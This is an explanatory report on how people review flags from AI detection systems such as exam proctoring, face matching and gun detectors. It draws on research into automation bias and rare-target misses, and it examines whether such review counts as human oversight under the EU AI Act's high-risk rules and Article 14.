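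*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies the same trade-off in payment fraud. The proposed system automates a type of decision only if random audits show a low enough error rate, and leaves the rest to analysts. Too few audits delay automation, while too many take more analyst time than they save. In simulations on three sets of financial data, people had to review between 24% and 46% of all cases, including audits.

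Deng also proves that past audits can't guarantee the current error rate without an assumption about how fast it can change. If students discover a new way to hide a phone in May, an audit of the January exams can't show how often it works. The university can test a new method with planted cheats, like those at Twente, as soon as it hears of the method, and reviewers need to watch only a few extra recordings. Planted cheats can't show how many real students use the method, but a random audit can estimate this if the method is visible on the recording.

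## How accurately people judge flagged cases

Of the 650 students the exam software flagged, 160 cheated and 490 didn't. A reviewer who made no mistakes would confirm only the 160 correct flags. One who is right about 90% of each group would confirm 144 correct flags and 49 false ones, so about a quarter of the 193 confirmed cases would be wrong.

That is still far better than no review, because the reviewer clears 441 honest students and raises precision from 25% to 75%. But the result depends heavily on the reviewer being right 90% of the time. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time would confirm 112 correct flags and 147 false ones, so most of the confirmed cases would be honest students. Experiments in medicine, airport security and face matching show when people get such cases wrong, and some found accuracy well below 90%.

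### Accepting a wrong flag

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without enough checking. A radiology experiment closely resembles the task of reviewing flags. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial AI program's markings and once without. In half of the scans, the program had marked something harmless as an aneurysm.

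Without the program, the three least experienced radiologists, who had worked in neuroradiology for no more than a year, rated 63.3% of the harmless spots as certainly not an aneurysm. When they saw the program's false markings, that share fell to 23.3%. Among three board-certified radiologists it fell from 60% to 46.7%, which could be chance, and among three very experienced neuroradiologists it stayed at 63.3%. Each percentage comes from only 30 ratings.

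The same program also helped the beginners, who read the scans faster with it and found all of the real aneurysms, compared with 69% on their own. Two of the nine radiologists said they would feel compelled for legal reasons to follow up a marked spot even if they doubted it. An instructor could feel similar pressure not to dismiss a flag that stays on file with the student's recording.

Experience gave less protection in a larger experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,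 the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The drop may be smaller among people who have not just seen ten right answers in a row. Exam reviewers, for example, find that three in four flags are false, so they have much less reason to trust the software.

People without medical training also let many errors through. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Half the participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures than the other half did, including fewer of the wrong ones.

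In a flag queue, either confirming or dismissing a flag can require this extra work. If an instructor has to write a report to confirm a flag but can dismiss it with one click, the extra work encourages dismissal, which favours the student. Software that required a written reason for every dismissal would encourage instructors to confirm flags instead.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no difference, but it was only £0.75. Nor did it matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by contrast, cites research in which early experience with a system strongly shaped how people used it later. Three examples may be too few to change people's views of AI.

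### Dismissing flags after false alarms

Reviewers can also trust a system too little. People start to ignore alarms after many false ones, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested this with 122 airport security screeners, who searched simulated X-ray images of cabin bags while an explosives detector of varying reliability raised alarms. The screeners acted on fewer alarms when the detector's precision was lower.

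Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond to alarms when precision is below 50%. The exam software's precision is 25%. A reviewer who has just dismissed nine flags triggered by barking dogs may dismiss the next noise flag too, without noticing that it is a voice reading out answers. Overall accuracy would not reveal this problem, because someone who dismissed all 650 flags without opening them would still judge 75% of them correctly.

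Very precise systems carry the opposite risk, that reviewers will trust them too much. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. False alerts are so rare in London's live face matching that an officer could work for months without seeing one, and might then be slow to recognise it.

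### Missing what is rare

In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in a hundred did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* lists later experiments with the same result for driving hazards, baggage images, mammograms and skin lesions. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and US airport screeners are also susceptible to the effect, which has proved hard to remove.

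Researchers have more than one explanation for why people miss rare targets. People who seldom find a target may start to demand stronger evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) analyse this shift across many experiments in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to wandering attention. The remedy depends on the explanation, because feedback might correct an overly strict standard, but people whose attention wanders probably need a break or more varied work.

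Flagging should reduce this kind of error, because cheating is more common among the flagged exam sessions (25%) than among all sessions (2%). The software also marks the moment to look at, whereas the people in these experiments had to find the target themselves.

The advantage disappears if precision is very low. At a base rate of 0.1%, the exam software raises 508 flags, of which eight are correct. A reviewer who misses 30% of real cases would overlook two or three of those eight. Gun detection is more extreme because reviewers have to stay alert for something most of them may never see.

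### Choosing among lookalikes

Some flagged cases are hard for anyone to judge. Face recognition software that searches a large database returns the faces most similar to the one in the picture, so the reviewer has to choose among lookalikes. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how accurately people make this choice, using Australian passport photographs. Participants saw a photograph and eight candidates that software had selected from a database of more than a million. They had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or decide that none matched. The right person appeared in half of the lists.

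| Group | Participants | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check such lists as part of their job | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport staff checked an average of 60 such lists a day at work but did no better than untrained people. Accuracy did not rise with years of service, though it ranged from 20% to 85% among individual passport officers and examiners. The task was harder than comparing two recent pictures of adults, because the photographs of the same person were typically taken years apart and a third of the applicants were children. White and colleagues also point out that a bigger database makes the reviewer's job harder, because it contains more people who look alike.

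Real searches return the right person in far fewer than half of their candidate lists. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner counted 81 matches or leads from 4,006 retrospective searches, about 2%. Reviewers of such lists mostly need to be good at rejecting candidates, and many people aren't. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) showed 149 online volunteers a surveillance picture of a robber and three candidates, who were presumably innocent people whose pictures the researchers had found online. The volunteers could answer "None of them", but 110 (74%) picked someone. The volunteers were not professionals, and most did badly on an attention check.

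Exam clips pose a different difficulty because reviewers have to interpret the exam rules. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the task's rules. Similarly, an exam reviewer will easily see that a "second face" is a poster, but may struggle to decide whether a glance to the left breaks a rule.

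### Where people do remove false flags

Review works well when the software's mistake is visible in the picture. Omnilert's staff dismissed 96% of the objects its software flagged in Baltimore County. Real guns at schools are so rare that nearly all of those dismissals must have been right. The reviewers at Twente also cleared all but one of the honest students, although they missed most of those who cheated.

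Human review also works when the reviewer can find out more. London's live face matching wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, presumably in most cases because they saw that the faces differed, and cleared the other six after a short conversation. An instructor with only a webcam clip cannot have that conversation without first telling the student about the suspicion.

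### Two reviewers for every flag

A second reviewer can remove most of the remaining false flags if the two reviewers make different mistakes. The table shows the results of several review arrangements for the 650 flags, assuming each reviewer is right 90% of the time.

| Arrangement | Cheats confirmed (of 160) | Honest students confirmed (of 490) | Share of confirmed cases that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
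| One reviewer | 144 | 49 | 25% |
| Two must agree, errors independent | 130 | 5 | 4% |
| Two must agree, some clips much harder than others | 133 | 16 | 11% |
| Two must agree, errors identical | 144 | 49 | 25% |
| Either can confirm, errors independent | 158 | 93 | 37% |

Each reviewer wrongly confirms one false flag in ten. If their errors are independent, both wrongly confirm only one in a hundred, or about five of the 490 false flags. But they also both confirm only 81% of the correct flags, so they miss 30 cheats, compared with 16 for a single reviewer. If the two always make the same mistakes, the results are the same as with one reviewer.

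The real result is probably somewhere in between, even if the reviewers never speak to each other. The third row assumes that 80% of the clips are easy, with a 2.5% chance of error, and 20% are hard, with a 40% chance. Each reviewer is still right 90% of the time on average, but both tend to misjudge the same hard clips, and 16 honest students remain. Beck and colleagues' experiment included planted errors that only 31% of participants caught, which suggests that such clusters of hard cases are common. Shared errors also limit the value of the AI Act's rule that two people must confirm certain biometric matches.

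If both reviewers must agree, the second only has to open the 193 flags, out of 650, that the first confirmed. This takes about 19 extra hours at six minutes each. But a second reviewer who knows that a colleague confirmed every case may go along with the colleague, as the radiologists went along with the program. The university could hide the first reviewer's decisions by mixing in some of the dismissed flags.

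For messages about suicide, a school may prefer to act if either reviewer is worried. This rule misses very few real cases, but more than a third of the cases confirmed this way are false alarms, so it only makes sense if the first response is gentle.

### Face matches and wrongful arrests

UK police make more than 300,000 retrospective face searches a year, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. An investigator submits a picture, such as a CCTV still, and the software compares it with stored photographs of people police have arrested. The result is meant to be a lead. A person compares the faces, and investigators must then look for other evidence before they act.

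HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, reported in November 2026 on its visits to seven forces and the National Crime Agency. Some less experienced investigators did not always understand that they had to corroborate a facial recognition match, according to HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match, leading to "inappropriate investigative action", according to the report as quoted in LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Experienced investigators generally understood the software's limits.

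A Home Office survey published at the same time suggests that the misunderstanding is widespread. A match does not meet the legal standard for evidence of identification, but about a third of respondents were wrong or unsure about this. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. The 779 respondents were 13% of those eligible, so they may not be typical.

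Nobody knows how often these checks fail, because forces rarely examine them. Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their searches. According to National Police Chiefs' Council figures reported by LBC, two forces audited the required number and ten audited more. Seven had no auditor, two had auditors without access to the database, and 22 submitted an incomplete return or none. The inspectors also could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's known bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

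If police arrest an innocent person because of a face match, two checks have gone wrong: comparing the faces and looking for other evidence. Each was either skipped or done without preventing the arrest. Public accounts seldom show whether or how anyone compared the faces, but they often suggest that police never looked for other evidence. Guariglia (2025), in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*, cites a Washington Post investigation and writes that US officers routinely arrested the software's top match without investigating first. Guariglia writes for EFF, which wants to ban police use of the technology, but the British inspectors, who consider it valuable, found a milder form of the same failure.

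Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant, after a search wrongly linked her to bank fraud in that state. Her lawyers say she had never been to Maryland and spent six months in jail. The arresting officers already had a warrant, so they had little reason to recheck the photographs. In April 2026, the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group, described her as the fourteenth person in the United States publicly known to have been wrongfully arrested by police after a false match, Eurasia Review reports. The true number may be higher, because the count includes only cases that became public.

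British police held Alvi Choudhury, from Southampton, for nine hours after he was wrongly matched to a burglary in Milton Keynes. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group, also mentions a roofer in Harlesden, north-west London, whose case reached court.

A further check can also repeat the first mistake. Suppose the software picks an innocent lookalike, and detectives put that person's photograph in a line-up. A witness may choose the photograph because of the same resemblance that misled the software, so the choice is not independent confirmation. Detroit restricted this practice in a 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongfully arrested in 2020. Detectives there may no longer base a line-up on a face match alone, or seek an arrest warrant based solely on a match and the resulting line-up.

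Eurasia Review proposes asking what would still connect a person to the offence if the software's suggestion were removed from the file. This test would also suit exams. Without the flag, there may be nothing to connect a student who looked left to cheating, but answers that match a website word for word would still be evidence with or without a webcam.

### Hiding the score

The simplest remedy for automation bias is to hide the software's assessment from the reviewer. In one fingerprint experiment, researchers shuffled the order of a database's search results before giving them to examiners. The examiners spent more time on whichever print was listed first and more often called it a match. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* found that people made more mistakes when a pair of faces had a wrong label than when the label was inconclusive. But correct labels could make people more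 accurate, so a reviewer who never sees the software's assessment also loses some help.

The study by Stewart and Kukucka gives weaker support for hiding scores. They randomly assigned confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84 to the three candidates. Participants rated the candidate with the highest score as most similar to the robber, but they picked all three about equally often, perhaps because even a score of 84 looked convincing. In a second task, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a piece of background information, and participants most often picked the one who had supposedly committed similar crimes before. This suggests that hiding a student's earlier flags from an exam reviewer could matter more than hiding the score.

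Even when the score is hidden, reviewers still know that the software flagged the clip. To hide this, the university would have to mix in unflagged clips. Adding one for every flagged clip would double the reviewing time from 65 hours to 130 and reduce the share of clips in the queue that show cheating.

Another option is to let reviewers judge first and show them the software's view afterwards. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment that did this, and the AI's answer still swayed participants. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. For students, it rose by 13.0 points and fell by 9.6. On these numbers, seeing the AI's answer helps overall if the AI is right more than about 26% of the time, or 42% for students. The exam software's flags are right 25% of the time. The comparison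 is rough, because X-rays aren't webcam clips, but it suggests that a second look with the score showing would gain little.

### Planting known cases

To compensate for the rarity of real threats, airport X-ray machines project stored images of guns, knives and bombs onto the pictures of real bags, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains. Screeners see threats more often and get frequent feedback on whether they found them. The airport also gets a record of each screener's performance, which real threats are too rare to provide.

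White and colleagues suggested inserting known matches into face searches for the same purpose, and Duolingo has added fake flags to its proctors' work. A university could add 50 clips of students known to be honest, which would take five hours. If a reviewer correctly dismissed 45 of them, the reviewer's true rate of correct dismissals would probably lie between about 79% and 96%. That range is too wide to rank reviewers of similar skill, but narrow enough to identify someone who confirms almost everything.

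Planted cases need to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Outside an exam office, planted cases can do harm. At Kenwood High School, a cancelled alert still brought armed police, so a planted gun image would have to stay within the reviewers' system.

### Choosing, training and resting reviewers

Specialist examiners performed about 20 points better than other passport staff but still got almost a third of the lists wrong. When the right person was on the list, they were as likely as anyone else to miss that person, but they picked the wrong face much less often. In a criminal investigation, that would mean fewer innocent suspects. The study included only seven examiners, too few to show whether training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability made them better.

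White and colleagues recommend testing people and choosing those who do the task well, since ability varies widely and seems stable. This is practical for a police force or a proctoring company with many reviewers, but a university that relies on each course's instructor to review flags can't choose its reviewers this way.

Training is more promising for teaching rules than for improving people's ability to compare faces. Investigators can learn that a match is not evidence without getting better at comparing faces, and HMICFRS accordingly recommends better training for them. Some evidence suggests that education can also reduce automation bias. Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point a target identification task, then offered advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets were less prone to automation bias than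 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The study cannot prove that training caused the difference, because the academy also selects its cadets, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

Regular breaks seem to matter less than who does the work. CASRA (2023), a Swiss centre for security research, reports from a study at one airport that screeners could work for 30 to 40 minutes with little or no loss in detection. Their performance fell when the workload was high, but differences between screeners explained more than five times as much of the variation in detection as time and workload combined.

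Pace also affects whether people can review properly. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grades for 82 exam answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases and on the kinds of answers the system tended to get wrong. A reviewer of exam flags could similarly spend a few seconds on a flag caused by a barking dog and more time on glances, whispers and absences that might indicate cheating.

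## Which flagging systems the EU oversight duty covers

The oversight duty in Article 14 of the AI Act applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, or because its purpose appears in Annex III, a list of uses in eight areas. Flagging systems that qualify normally do so through Annex III, under biometrics, education or law enforcement. The list is exhaustive and names specific uses within each area, so a system isn't covered just because a school or police force uses it.

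Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose described by its provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the list of high-risk uses. A provider can't avoid the list by ruling out exams in its terms of service if its sales material shows students taking one. A customer who gives a high-risk purpose to a system that isn't high-risk takes on the provider's duties.

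Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that a provider must assess and reduce the system's risks, write detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has lighter duties, such as assigning competent people to oversee it and telling those affected that it is in use.

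### Dates and systems already in use

The Annex III duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which entered into force a few days before that date, postponed them to 2 December 2027. The European Union said it did so mainly because the technical standards and the national enforcement authorities were late. A provider that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding duty. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems was finished by then, on quality management.

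Systems already on the market when the duties start to apply get a grace period, which may matter more than the delay. It covers a type and model, not just the copies already sold, and ends if the design changes significantly. A vendor that first sells an exam tool in the EU in 2026 can therefore sell the same tool to new universities in 2029 without complying with Article 14. The Commission's draft still gives the old cut-off date of 2 August 2026, but the amended rule sets the cut-off at the date the relevant duties start to apply, which is now 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems.

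Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are unchanged. This deadline applies to police forces, and to state universities if they count as public authorities. A private university could keep using an unchanged tool indefinitely.

The rule gives vendors an odd incentive to leave poor detectors alone, because a vendor that redesigns its detector to raise fewer false flags may lose the grace period. The strength of this incentive will depend largely on whether regulators treat retraining a detector as a significant change.

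### What the draft guidelines put in and leave out

The Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, it extended the consultation by a month to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year. It had not published the final version by early December. Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities will probably start from them, though. The table shows how the draft treats the main kinds of flagging system.

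| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software that flags cheating during exams, live or from recordings | Yes | Annex III lists the detection of prohibited behaviour during tests |
| Cameras that compare passers-by with a watchlist | Yes, where the Act allows them at all | They identify people who take no active part |
| Searching a face database with a CCTV still | Yes | Same reason |
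| Police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture" | Yes | They infer an emotion from the body |
| Police software that flags people's posts for possible extremism | Yes | It profiles people to detect crime |
| Plagiarism checks on homework | No | Students do homework outside a supervised test |
| Cameras that flag bullying in school corridors | No, unless they also identify people remotely | No test is taking place |
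| Police detection of weapons or suspicious parcels | No | It looks for objects |
| Police detection of gunshots | No | It analyses sounds |
| Police detection of running, raised arms or a fighting stance | No | It identifies nobody |
| Police tracking of a suspect by clothing and body outline | No | It uses no biometric data |

Exam proctoring software is the clearest case. It is covered if it both monitors students and detects prohibited behaviour during a test that counts towards a grade or evaluation, whether students sit the test at home or in a hall. The entry covers tests "in the context of or within" educational institutions, so it is unclear whether it includes a test like Duolingo's, which a company runs but universities use for admission. The company could argue that it isn't an educational institution, although "in the context of" may be broad enough to include its test.

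The draft sets three conditions for face matching: the system must aim to establish who someone is, do so without their active involvement, and compare their biometric data with a reference database. A sign telling passers-by about the cameras doesn't make them actively involved. The draft excludes a face scanner that fans step up to when entering a stadium, even if it checks for banned people, because the fans take an active part.

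High-risk status doesn't make a use lawful. The Act prohibits police from using real-time biometric identification in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent imminent threats, or to find suspects of certain serious crimes. London's police, who are outside EU law, put some people on watchlists only to check that they are complying with court orders. A force in an EU city probably could not do the same. The prohibition doesn't cover searches made after the event, like the one that led police to Alvi Choudhury, but these are still high-risk.

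Some of the distinctions in the table are narrow. A body camera that flags an "aggressive posture" is high-risk because it infers anger from movement and facial expression, while software that flags a "fighting stance" is not, because it only detects body position. Both could flag the same man with raised fists. The European Commission says that a vendor can't avoid the rule by calling an emotion an attitude, but a vendor that describes its product only in terms of body position does seem to avoid it.

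Whether a flagging system is high-risk can depend as much on who uses it as on the technology. Police software that reads people's posts and flags potential extremists is high-risk. The draft doesn't mention message scanners like Gaggle, but they would very likely fall outside the category, because they don't monitor tests and the draft doesn't count analysis of typed text as biometric. A school also wouldn't be acting on behalf of the police just by passing on what it finds. In the Commission's view, a private body does so only if the police delegate a task to it or ask for its help in specific cases. Following a legal duty to report, like Tennessee's, would not be enough for a private school.

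The draft also omits gun detection in schools, and its examples of weapon detection concern the police. A system like Omnilert's would almost certainly fall outside the category too, because it recognises objects and the only student monitoring that Annex III lists under education is monitoring during tests.

### Why a reviewer does not change the category

Under paragraph 70 of the Commission's draft, human review doesn't take a system out of the category, because only the system's intended purpose matters and a reviewer doesn't change it. Software that looks for cheating in exams still has that purpose if an instructor opens every clip. A vendor therefore can't avoid the category by arguing that a person looks at every flag and the software decides nothing, as Proctorio says of its own software and exam integrity.

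Under the draft, a high-risk flagging system stays high-risk when a human reviews its flags. If adding a reviewer took it out of that category, the oversight duty would apply only to systems that nobody oversees, and a provider that added a reviewer to meet the duty would no longer be subject to it. The same rule applies in other fields, so a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking.

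Human involvement has a small role under paragraph 71. It can help a provider show that its system performs only a minor task, and the Act exempts some such systems.

### The four exemptions and the rule on profiling

Under Article 6(3), a system with a purpose listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it meets at least one of four conditions.

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by year group or finding duplicate files.
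- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a finished text.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. An example is a tool that notices when a teacher suddenly marks more harshly.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or searching documents.

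None of the exempt systems materially influences the decision. The European Commission reads the exemptions narrowly because they limit rules that protect fundamental rights.

Under paragraph 93 of the Commission's draft, most exam flagging systems do not count as performing a procedural task, even though the software only sorts recordings for a person to watch. Labelling material as "useful" or "less useful", or giving it a score or rank, involves a judgement about what matters and is likely to affect the assessment more broadly. Limited review time supports this reasoning. If a university has 650 flags and time for 200, the ranking determines which 450 students nobody will look at. The preparatory exemption doesn't apply either, because it excludes systems that evaluate the specific case.

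None of the four exemptions applies if the system profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health, reliability or behaviour. A tool that looks for odd patterns in how reviewers handled past flags could qualify for the third exemption, but if it also assessed the reviewers' personal characteristics, it would be profiling them and would be high-risk. The draft reaches the same conclusion about a similar tool that checks recruiters' decisions.

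Providers judge for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must write down their reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in the EU database. The 2026 amendment simplified registration but kept both duties. A national authority can ask for the written assessment, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. A university can check the database before buying a system.

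### Flagging a student or confirming a suspicion

One example in the draft applies these exemptions to exam proctoring. A human proctor notices that a student keeps looking away from the screen or types in a strange rhythm. The proctor asks an AI system, trained on known cases of cheating, to confirm or deny the suspicion. The system analyses the student's data and reports that the behaviour is consistent with cheating, and the proctor decides whether to take the matter further. The Commission regards this tool as exempt because it improves the result of a completed human activity, but the same software would have been high-risk if it had flagged the student first.

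Software that flags first examines everyone, so it can wrongly flag many more honest students than software that only checks proctors' suspicions. In the 10,000-session example, it wrongly flagged 490. Suppose instead that proctors suspect 100 students, 25 of whom are cheating, and submit only those cases to the software. With the same recall of 80% and false positive rate of 5%, it would flag 20 of the cheats and about four of the 75 honest students. About 84% of the flagged students would be cheating, compared with 25% of those the proctors suspected.

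That result assumes that the proctor and the software make unrelated mistakes, but their mistakes will often be related. Software trained on glances and head movements is likely to flag a student whose tic made the proctor suspicious. If the software confirmed 60% of the proctor's mistaken suspicions, it would flag 45 honest students along with the 20 cheats, and only 31% of the confirmed suspicions would be right. The proctor would have learned very little from the software but would probably feel much surer.

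The exempt tool may be more dangerous to the individual student than one that flags first. When software flags first, the reviewer can look at the clip with an open mind, but a proctor who reads the exempt tool's report already suspects the student. Radiologists with no prior suspicion accepted many false markings from a program, and a suspicious proctor has even less reason to question the software's report.

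The example also fits badly with the rest of the draft. The exemption requires a completed human activity with a result, whereas a suspicion is a reason to begin an assessment. The European Commission says elsewhere that an improvement must not replace the human result with a materially different one, yet this tool can indicate that the proctor's suspicion is wrong. A report that a student's behaviour is consistent with cheating also looks very much like an evaluation of personal behaviour, which is profiling. The example doesn't address this, although no exemption can apply if the tool does profiling.

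So the difference in risk might justify lighter duties for a tool that examines few students, but it doesn't justify dropping the oversight duty for the students who are examined. The exemption would better suit a more limited tool, such as one that corrects the times in a proctor's finished report.

The exemption is hard to extend to tools that flag students. If a vendor sells one product that both flags students and confirms suspicions, the draft treats the whole product as high-risk. A university that bought a tool for confirming suspicions and ran it on every recording would be changing the tool's purpose to a high-risk one, and would take on the provider's duties.

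### Poor precision without an oversight duty

In general, the Commission argues that a narrow category is proportionate because the Act should burden only uses that carry a significant risk, and most systems in the eight areas don't. For police systems, the draft adds that Annex III mainly addresses AI that is applied directly to people or can materially influence decisions. Mondaq's legal commentary *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) says that the Commission resisted pressure to read the category broadly.

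Responses to the consultation differed. The e-Assessment Association, which represents the digital testing field, argues in *Not all AI in assessment is high risk* that regulation should stay proportionate and draw on evidence from organisations that already run digital assessments. According to CADE's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*, the Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, asked for clearer interpretations and warned that several of the draft guidance's examples could lead to inconsistent application of the Act. Under the suspicious proctor example, for instance, two authorities could classify the same tool differently.

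The Commission's reasoning is convincing for a camera that detects abandoned parcels, but less so for a gun detector, which examines what a person is holding and can bring armed police to them within minutes. The software at Kenwood High School brought armed police to Taki Allen without identifying him.

Whether a system is classed as high-risk does not depend on its precision. London's live face matching, where almost every alert is correct, would be high-risk if it were lawful in the EU. The category would not include Baltimore County's gun detection, where hardly any alert required a call to the police, or Gaggle, although officials in Lawrence dismissed most of its alerts. It also excludes microphones that report a backfiring car as gunfire.

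Accuracy can't be the only test of risk, because face matching that never made a mistake would still let the police follow people around a city. But human oversight mainly protects against mistakes, and the Act doesn't require it for several systems that make many of them.

The Commission cannot close this gap in its guidelines, because they can only interpret the list in Annex III. It must review the list every year and can add new uses through a separate legal act if certain conditions are met. Until it adds gun detection, an EU school with a gun detector may have duties under data protection law, but Article 14 doesn't require anyone at the school to be able to stop an alert.

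## Whether reviewing flags amounts to oversight under Article 14

A university that uses exam proctoring software usually has a lecturer or a vendor's proctor who is supposed to look at the flags. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, two articles determine whether the university needs anything more. Article 14 sets out the kind of oversight a provider's system must allow, and Article 26 sets out whom the deployer must put in charge of it.

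### What the provider builds and what the deployer staffs

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the provision as amended in July 2026, is mostly about design. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use (paragraph 1). The purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, in particular risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and the provider can build them into the system, specify them for the deployer to carry out, or do both (paragraph 3).

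Paragraph 4 lists what the people overseeing the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The left column of the table follows paragraph 4, and the other two columns give examples for exam software.

| The overseer must be able to | The provider could build | The university could arrange |
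|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions | Error rates in the manual; figures on flags per exam | Training, and someone who looks at the figures |
| Remain aware of automation bias | A screen that shows the clip before the risk rating | Practice with wrong flags, and enough time |
| Interpret the output correctly | A note of what triggered each flag | A reviewer who knows the exam rules |
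| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | A dismiss button that also clears the risk rating | Permission to dismiss a flag without a colleague's approval |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A way to halt the monitoring without ending the exam | Someone on duty who can order a halt |

Article 26 also requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to use them in monitoring the system. If a deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, the deployer must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Deployers must normally keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. That duty doesn't clearly extend to the exam video, which one platform deletes after 30 days by default. Otherwise, deployers are free to organise their own staff and resources.

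Neither article requires a person to look at every flag, and neither provides that looking at every flag is enough.

### The case for flag review, step by step

A university that wanted to change nothing could argue as follows.

1. The reviewer is the person to whom the university has assigned oversight.
2. By working through the flags, the reviewer monitors the system and notices malfunctions.
3. The reviewer knows that people tend to rely too much on software.
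4. The reviewer can dismiss any flag, and so can override or stop the system.
5. If someone does all this, oversight is effective.

If all five statements are true, the university complies. Each of them is open to objection, though some of the objections have good answers.

### Whether a reviewer is an overseer

For Baum and Laux, a reviewer who must confirm a flag before anyone reports the student is a gate, and so part of the process. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared to monitor the process and step in, and who is in a position to substantially reduce the risks from AI. An overseer can do this without taking part in every decision.

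In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. In one example, software looks for bleeding in brain scans. The doctors who review its flags belong, with the software, to what the researchers call the task layer. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits decisions and safety officers who check whether the software is getting worse. Baum and Laux both co-wrote the paper, so it isn't independent support for their view.

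The Act's wording is fairly strong evidence that legislators expected some overseers to be decision-makers as well. Its provision on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, and the people most likely to over-rely on a recommendation are those who use it to decide. Baum and Laux also say that they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms.

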